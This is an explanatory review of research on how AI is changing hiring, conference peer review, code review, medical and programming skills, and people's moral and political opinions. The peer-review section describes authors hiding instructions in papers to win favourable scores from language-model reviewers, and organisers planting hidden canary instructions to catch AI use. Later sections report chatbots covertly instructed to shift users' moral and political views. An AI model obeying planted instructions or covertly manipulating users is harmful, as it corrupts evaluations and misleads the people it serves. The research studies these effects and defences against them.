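In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, evaluators' demand for costlier checks, such as third-party verification of a candidate's background, rose by about 6 to 9% when writers had access to ChatGPT. *Labor market signals* (2026), a paper listed by Tilburg University and accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, describes two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standardised passages that matter less to recruiters. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, callbacks rose at first because the tool improved the tailoring that employers had been paying for. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more. Recruiters can favour such letters only if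 they can identify them, which they could not do on Freelancer.com.

The best-documented change in how employers select workers is that they rely more on reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimated the rise from $28 to $46, and Cui and colleagues found that a worker's rank on the platform became about 5% more predictive of callbacks, though not of hiring. Galdin and Silbert's data end in July 2024, and Cui and colleagues' end in September 2023. There is much less evidence from 2025 and 2026. Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn report that job applications rose by 45% in a year, which many people attribute partly to AI. That increase puts pressure on employers to change their methods, but it doesn't show how they responded.

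Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* describes options for employers, including live conversations and tests for more valuable jobs. Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. The article gives no figures on how many employers have adopted these proposals.

Each alternative has drawbacks. Relying on reputation favours people who already have a record, and Cui and colleagues warn that newcomers may find it harder to enter the market. On Freelancer.com, workers who had never been hired on the platform sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards, so reputation was becoming more important just as more applications came from people without one. School leavers and college applicants usually have no comparable record to offer. A trial contract would let a newcomer show what she can do, but an employer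 with sixty applications can offer only a few trials.

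## Peer review with AI on both sides

Scientific conferences also choose among a growing number of written applications, but there AI helps both applicants and reviewers. Machine learning conferences publish full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. Three leading ones are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026.

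### How a conference decides

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes how ICLR reviews papers. Researchers bid for the papers they want to review, and an algorithm makes the assignments. Each paper usually gets at least three reviews, with scores from 1 to 10, where 5 is slightly below the standard for acceptance and 6 slightly above. The authors reply, and reviewers can change their scores. An area chair, who oversees a group of papers, then weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection in a "metareview". More senior chairs compare these recommendations and make the final decision.

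Chance played a part in peer review before AI was involved. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers independently and disagreed on about a quarter of them.

ICLR publishes the reviews and scores of every paper, including those it rejects. Its records begin well before ChatGPT, so researchers have a baseline that they lack for most workplaces. NeurIPS and ICML mostly publish reviews of accepted papers only, but their rules are public and their organisers run experiments on the review process.

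### How many reviews involve AI

Russo Latona and colleagues ran GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. They ran it on reviews from earlier years to measure how often it wrongly flagged human writing. After subtracting that rate, they estimated that 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. The true share was probably higher, because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that the detector missed.

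For ICLR 2026, Pangram, which sells an AI detector, classified 21% of reviews as entirely AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. *Sem-Detect (2026)* compared its own method with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference. Pangram's detector labelled 24% of the reviews AI-generated and 32% AI-refined, while Sem-Detect labelled 5% AI-generated and 61% AI-refined. Both methods found AI involvement in most reviews, but their results differed on how much of the work the reviewers had done themselves.

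The longest comparison is in Gusev's *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026). He applied two detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, to reviews from several venues, including the ICLR 2027 reviews, which became public in November 2026. He set each detector's threshold to flag only 0.1% of about 110,000 reviews from before 2023.

| Reviews | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
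| ICLR 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 51.5% | 30.2% |

The detectors diverge after 2025 partly because they respond differently to light editing. When Gusev had a language model polish human reviews without changing their points, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck 7.7%. MELD also flagged all of 5,000 fully generated reviews, while GigaCheck missed about a third. So we can't tell from a MELD flag whether a reviewer used a model to tidy her English or to generate a review without reading the paper. But this kind of polishing alone could not explain the ICLR 2027 figure, because MELD would have flagged only about 40% of reviews even if every reviewer had done it.

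Reviewers' own accounts fit the higher estimates. In a survey by Kim and colleagues after ICML 2026, about half of the 1,311 respondents said they had used a language model at some point in the review process.

### Scores and acceptance

At ICLR 2024, scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average than scores in human reviews of the same papers. To test whether this affected decisions, Russo Latona and colleagues matched each paper that had one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had only human reviews. The two papers' scores had to be identical except for one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with a paper that human reviewers scored 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points, from a base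 of 73.6%.

Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, and they might have given the same scores without it.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examines whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers, using more than 125,000 paper-review pairs. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers an extra 0.25 points and AI-assisted papers an extra 0.63. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for paper quality, because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

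Sharma and colleagues also had language models write complete reviews, but their ratings were too similar to distinguish good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than the models alone, so they were evidently still exercising some judgement. Area chairs who used AI seem to have done so too. For papers with equal scores, AI-assisted metareviews recommended acceptance more often than human ones, while fully generated metareviews tended to be harsher.

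The organisers of ICML 2026 ran a large randomised trial of rules on reviewers' use of AI, assigning reviewers to one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to conservative reviewers. Those papers had an acceptance rate of 27.0% and an average score of 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 26.5% and 3.32 for the rest. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

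This is good evidence that replacing a ban with limited use did little to change decisions, but much weaker evidence about AI use itself, because many reviewers broke the ban. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram's detector classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive one, a difference of 13 percentage points. If AI assistance raises a score by 0.14 points, as at ICLR 2024, and the policy changed the behaviour of 13% of reviewers, the average score would rise by less than 0.02 points. An effect that small could easily have gone unnoticed, because the 95% confidence interval in the trial's comparison of reviews of the same papers ran from −0.067 to 0.071.

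### Reviewers who raise the same problems

A conference asks several people to review each paper partly because they notice different things. Average scores would not show whether reviewers still do. Gusev had a language model list the problems raised in each review and match those that were the same. He measured overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. If one review raises four problems, another raises ten and they share one, the overlap is 25%.

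At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Across those two years, two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. AI's writing style explains little of this, because rewriting human reviews with a language model raised their overlap by less than one point. If reviewers consult similar models, they may receive similar criticisms. Each review could then be reasonable while the set as a whole became less informative.

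Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Undetected AI use might explain this, but so might ICLR's new review form for 2027, which asked for "critical" strengths and weaknesses and could have steered reviewers towards the same main problems. The measurements also need some caution because language models did the extracting and matching, no human checked the matching, and AI systems wrote the paper's code and text under human supervision. The practical loss so far is moderate. A third review added 5.46 new problems in 2027, down from 6.12 the year before. Nobody has tested whether the missing criticisms were valuable.

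### Feedback on reviewers' drafts

The best evidence of benefit comes from ICLR 2025, where Thakkar and colleagues tested a system that commented on reviews instead of writing them. It looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of a language model drafted comments, and further copies merged them, removed inaccurate or petty ones and formatted the result. Reviewers received only feedback that passed automated checks. It arrived about an hour after they submitted their reviews, and they could ignore it.

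One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the system flagged that the paper contained results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Of the 18,946 reviews that received it, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Authors' replies to reviewers selected for feedback were 6% longer, and those reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. In a blind comparison of 100 reviews before and after revision, two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but the sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Length may also have influenced the result, since Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews padded with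 useless text.

The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. One would expect little effect on decisions from a system that didn't see the scores or propose new criticisms. The trial comes close to the pilot study that Selbst and colleagues recommend, because it measured how people responded before the tool became routine. But a single round can't show whether reviewers would write first drafts less carefully once they expected a machine to catch the problems.

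### Hidden text, bans and open AI reviews

Some authors have responded to reviewers' use of AI by addressing the AI in their papers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing (2026)* mentions papers at ICML 2025 that contained hidden instructions meant to get favourable scores from language models. This is the same kind of reactivity as a university's efforts to improve its ranking, because it targets the judgement without improving the work.

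ICML's organisers used the technique on reviewers by hiding instructions in papers covered by the conservative policy, which banned AI. The instructions told a language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this detected AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. Many of them had also submitted papers, and the organisers rejected 497 of those papers without further review. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

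Achieving that certainty meant missing most violations. The method flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, but in the anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers who said they were under the ban admitted to using a language model. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could easily get around the method and that it may catch only the most careless. Some survey respondents called it "already obsolete". People can thus learn to hide their use of AI when it is penalized.

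The bans and penalties are still deliberate repair, because the organisers were trying to protect the purpose of peer review. ICML's decision to offer two policies and study the results, a year after it banned AI in reviewing, was also deliberate repair. But repairs can work against each other. To find enough reviewers, ICML requires a nominated reviewer for every paper, and the survey's respondents often blamed overwork for their improper use of AI. Many recommended giving each reviewer fewer papers, which is hard while submissions keep growing.

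Other venues have different rules. In 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for its output. Kim and colleagues describe several venues that now produce AI reviews openly. AAAI, another large AI conference, added AI-generated reviews to the human ones in 2026 but left the decisions to people. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is showing AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviewers. The journal TMLR is deploying an AI reviewer to assess whether papers are sound.

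### Whether a review is still one expert's judgement

On paper, both of ICML's policies still make reviewers fully responsible for what they submit, and the permissive one forbids them to delegate judgement. Most survey respondents seemed to share this standard. They broadly supported using AI to edit text or understand a paper, but were much less willing to let it identify strengths and weaknesses or assess originality.

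In practice, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use, and 14.8% had used a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. One respondent admitted being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Yet 82.6% of reviewers who used AI said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews, and most reported no change in their sense of ownership. Some may now regard a review as their own if they can defend it, even if they did not form the opinion themselves. That would be a value shift, but the survey can't establish one because it has no earlier answers for comparison. It also over-represented reviewers who had won awards for their work and excluded those caught breaking the rules.

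Signs of change are clearer in what institutions will accept. AAAI and TMLR have allowed assessments that no expert wrote, and 53.9% of the survey's respondents supported some kind of trial at ICML. Such reviews are labeled, so an area chair can decide how much weight to give them. She has no label to go by when an ordinary review contains a model's opinion under a person's name. Employers who could not tell who had written a letter came to discount all good letters, but no study has measured whether area chairs now discount reviews in the same way. Nearly half of the area chairs in the survey had used a language model themselves, often to combine the reviewers' opinions into one.

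## People who check the work of AI

Organisations often let AI do a task on the assumption that a competent person will catch its errors. Kentucky's judges could overrule a risk score, conferences hold reviewers responsible for text that a model helped them write, and software companies have engineers read code that a machine produced. To catch errors, a person needs time to look, the skill to recognise a mistake, and the persistence to keep searching after months of finding very few. She may have all three when the system is released, but working with it can change that.

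### Twice as much code per reviewer

Programmers check one another's work through code review. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague comments on it, asks for corrections or approves it. The approved change then goes into the shared code, which is called merging.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use.

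The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 30% when she starts using AI, while her colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is a rise of about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18).

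The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the company announced its target. It rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising with use. The main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46% by the end of the period, with company-wide trends accounting for the rest of the increase. Two stricter methods give average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

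Developers don't seem to have gamed this target by splitting one change into three, though a target like this can encourage the kind of gaming that university rankings did. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured how useful the added code was.

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times what it had been, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

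The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also tripled. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If 11% of the earlier ones and 32% of the later ones had no human review, the number without it rose from 11 to about 99.

Reviewers did not get faster, either. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a reviewer's comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall waiting times fell only because more changes skipped human review, some through automatic approval.

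### Whether the code got worse

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the researchers found that developers who merged an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

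The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers who approve more readily will keep it high. Reverts are better evidence, but developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a fault. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. But a silent approval does not prove that the reviewer skipped the code, and the AI reviewers may have caught as many faults as people used to. If so, the company lost little by changing who does the checking. It could not have learned this from the number of merged pull requests, the measure it chose, because that number goes up whether or not anyone has read them.

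The company was also unusually favourable for AI, with unlimited budgets and many new repositories (where programmers keep a project's code). In repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain in output was only 12% and not statistically significant. At a firm with mostly old code, AI might therefore add fewer changes and put less pressure on reviewers.

### Endoscopists without the software

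Overloaded reviewers may be as capable as ever, and a company can help them by hiring more reviewers. The safeguard is harder to restore if reviewers have become worse at the task itself. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

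*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others. The comparison leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

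The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) when they worked without it afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. A commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine.

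That wording is too strong for a before-and-after comparison, because the centres' workload also rose. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors who see many more patients may hurry. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, when they do most of their searching, so they could not test this explanation.

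Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The highest initial rate, 39.7% at one centre, dropped by 12.1 percentage points, and unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. It is unclear whether patients came to serious harm, because the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was about 0.06 in both periods.

Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have changed their habits without losing any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to decision support become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI assisted them. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study,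 told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling and that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

The study also shows that whether a tool appears to help can depend on the baseline. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they performed with AI. Their rate without it in the same months was 22.4%, so the software seems to have added 2.9 percentage points. But the rate with AI was still 3.1 points lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before the software arrived, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A trial that randomly assigns patients to AI or no AI after doctors have come to rely on the software would detect the gain and miss the earlier loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit in published trials, but they have not shown that the doctors in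 those trials had already changed in this way.

### Learning to program with an assistant

The Polish doctors had learned their craft before the software existed, but people who begin their careers with AI may never acquire the skill needed to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They gave a randomly chosen half of the programmers an AI assistant that could produce complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

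The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, which is a gap of 17 points. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is plausible. The median programmer ran into three errors without the assistant and only one with it, so those who worked alone had more practice diagnosing them. Programmers would also need this skill most when checking code written by AI.

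Not everyone with the assistant learned less. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants by how they had used it.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
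| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people in the last three rows did about as well as those without an assistant, or better. Those who asked only about concepts were also faster than everyone except the people who had the assistant write everything. The people who kept asking it to fix or check their code had the worst results and were the slowest.

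The groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Perhaps the more curious or able programmers asked for explanations and would have scored well anyway. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants remembered a month later. They were paid by the session and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write and run code with less human involvement to have a larger effect, but they did not test any.

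Larger trials in other subjects support the same conclusion. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes one with about a thousand secondary-school pupils. Access to a tutor based on GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but they scored 17% lower than pupils without AI when they later sat an exam unaided. In another trial, with 968 participants, people who practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed and guided them improved by nearly one standard deviation. The outcome seems to depend on whether people do the practising themselves. However, the review cautions that these trials randomised the tools people received, not how they thought while using them.

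### Pace, responsibility and acceptable work

An engineer who knows that explanations would teach her more may still ask for finished code if everyone around her is working faster. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes how such pressure built up at a 200-person American technology company. Over eight months, Ye watched people work, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that others would once have done, and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. They sent prompts over lunch and ran AI processes in the background while they reviewed code.

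In a passage of the article quoted by FlowingData (2026), expectations rose because people could see what their colleagues were producing and that became normal, without managers necessarily demanding more speed. Ye told Laura Counts of the business school at Berkeley that "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". Ye also warned that constant task switching and too little rest can impair judgement and lead to more errors. The warning is reasonable, but the study did not count errors, and it covers a single firm with no comparison group.

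The records in He et al. show signs of the same changes. The share of developers' activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. Managers' code output rose by about 86% when they adopted AI, more than any other group's, which suggests that they took on programming they had previously left to their staff.

Some employers now explicitly expect their staff to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which told all employees that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation", and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt it. These policies hold people accountable for using the tools, but there is much less evidence on who answers for the mistakes. At the company that set out to double its output, AI could write a change, another AI tool could review it and a rule could approve it. He and colleagues do not report whom the company held responsible if such a change failed.

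The target for merged pull requests gave developers little reason to check code carefully. An engineer who spends an afternoon finding a fault in a colleague's code adds nothing to her own count and may lower his. Kentucky's judges also had uneven incentives, though theirs favored detention, since they could expect blame for releasing someone who reoffended but rarely for detaining someone unnecessarily.

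It is harder to tell whether colleagues' standards for acceptable work have changed. Reviewers at the company already approved about half of all pull requests without comment before the target, but letting a third of changes through with no human review was new. Usage logs cannot show whether engineers now think this is good enough, which would be a value shift, or dislike it but lack the time to do better.

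People may also use AI when they have agreed to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. A manager who sets aside unaided practice for junior staff could find that they use AI anyway, as ICML's reviewers often did despite its ban.

### When the lost skill was the safeguard

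One objection is that losing a skill does no harm if the tool is reliable and always available. Accountants do less arithmetic by hand than they used to, and their clients are no worse off. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because a programmer who forgets the exact form of a command can look it up in seconds.

The objection is weaker for skills that people use to catch the tool's mistakes. The number of errors that get past a checker is

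*n* × *e* × (1 − *c*),

where *n* is the number of pieces of work, *e* the share that contain an error and *c* the share of errors that the checker catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes 100 changes, 5% contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of those. One error gets through. A better model then cuts the error rate to 2%, but the reviewer is now tired or out of practice and catches only 30%. The number rises to 1.4, even though the tool has improved. If the volume also grows to 310 changes, more than four errors get through.

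A large enough improvement in the tool can outweigh the loss. With an error rate of 0.5%, the same poor reviewer would let through about one error in 310 changes, no more than the good reviewer missed in the original 100. So the objection may be right where tools improve quickly and the remaining errors are easy to fix. It is less convincing where a single missed error can do great harm, as with a cancer or a security flaw in a bank's software.

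None of these studies measured *c* directly. The study by He and colleagues counted reviews but not the faults reviewers caught. Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors searched on their own, and Shen and Tamkin gave a quiz. The evidence that people become worse at checking AI is therefore indirect. It is stronger for overload and learning than for the loss of an established skill.

Before people can rely on the tool, someone also has to establish that it is reliable. If a company judges its coding assistant by the number of faults that engineers report, the assistant will look more reliable when engineers stop noticing faults. AI reviewers can help, but they will miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code if they share its blind spots. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers.

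The company could find out more by having experienced engineers thoroughly review a random sample of the changes that nobody read. This would take some of the time AI saved, and the company would need to keep enough engineers who can still do such reviews. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any output target. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer.

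## Chatbots that change moral and political judgements

A doctor who searches less carefully because of AI may still care just as much about finding adenomas. Other experiments have tested whether AI can change people's opinions and moral judgements, usually by comparing their views before and after a short conversation.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated how immoral the act was from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

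In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario under hidden instructions to move the participant's rating. If the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, for instance by mentioning the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for a stricter view, and at exactly 5 it chose a direction at random. In the other four rounds, a control chatbot talked about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated the acts again. Of these, 26 had experienced all three kinds of conversation (lenient, strict and neutral), and their average ratings were as follows.

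| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic (control) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, ratings under leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81, while control ratings went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

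### Regression to the mean

Some of this movement could occur without persuasion. Ratings depend partly on chance, such as a person's mood, so unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, as may have happened with the Polish adenoma detection rates. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would have tended to move anyway. The control average does not show this drift because it combines high and low ratings, which move in opposite directions.

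The study's overall index of persuasion has the same problem. It measures the change as a share of the first rating, and counts it as positive if it went the way the chatbot argued in the persuasion rounds, but only if the rating rose in the control rounds. Suppose one rating drifts from 3 to 4 and another from 7 to 6, regardless of what the conversation is about. If the chatbot argued for a higher rating in the first case and a lower one in the second, the index would average 0.24 in the persuasion rounds and 0.10 in the control rounds, even though the chatbot had no effect.

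Teng and colleagues reply to this objection in a supplementary analysis. They split the control ratings into those above and below 5 and compare each group with the matching persuasion condition. During the session, ratings changed only in the persuasion conditions, and the difference from the controls was significant in both directions, though only narrowly for leniency (p = 0.045). This is good evidence that the immediate effect is real.

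Teng and colleagues' argument that the effect lasted is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the difference between them shrank. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would need to compare the change from the first rating to the third with the same change in the split controls, and the supplement doesn't report that comparison.

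### What a changed rating means

The control chatbot never discussed the scenario, so the study can't separate the effect of the persuasive chatbot's arguments from that of thinking about the scenario for five minutes. Teng and colleagues also infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That doesn't follow, since people can like someone they know is trying to change their mind.

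The title refers to moral values, but participants only rated the eight acts they had already seen. Someone who became more forgiving of one manager because the chatbot brought up his circumstances may still care about fairness as much as before. A change in her values should also affect how she judges scenarios she hasn't discussed. It might affect how much punishment she thinks people deserve too, but the chatbot's overall effect on punishment ratings was modest and had disappeared after two weeks.

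### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI can also influence opinions by suggesting words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment of this kind on a public issue, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, while the others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model set up to argue for one side.

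Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good for society, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. This happened even though participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on attitudes was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. When the assistant contradicted their views, only 30% of participants noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

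Jakesch and colleagues had no baseline measure of participants' opinions. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in education with an assistant biased in favour of the tests. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The second experiment recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

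Williams-Ceci mentions several possible explanations. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written or adjust them to be consistent with it, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. The last explanation fits best with the first experiment, in which attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

### When a warning helps

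Williams-Ceci and her colleagues also told some participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, but neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked better in conversations with chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with language models instructed to change their minds. A short notice that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side of an issue reduced the change in attitudes by 48%.

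Showing people a chatbot's instructions can reduce its influence more than only telling them it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults. Without a notice, the chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions. Since August 2026, the European Union has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. That information was of little use in this experiment because at least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they were talking to an AI.

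Participants who had seen the instructions argued back more. Arguing back may be easier with a chatbot's claims than with a sentence in one's own essay, which could explain why warnings failed for autocomplete. The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect a partial benefit, since it spread 1,097 people across four topics and several conditions. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, which had 1,216 participants, the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance on its own.

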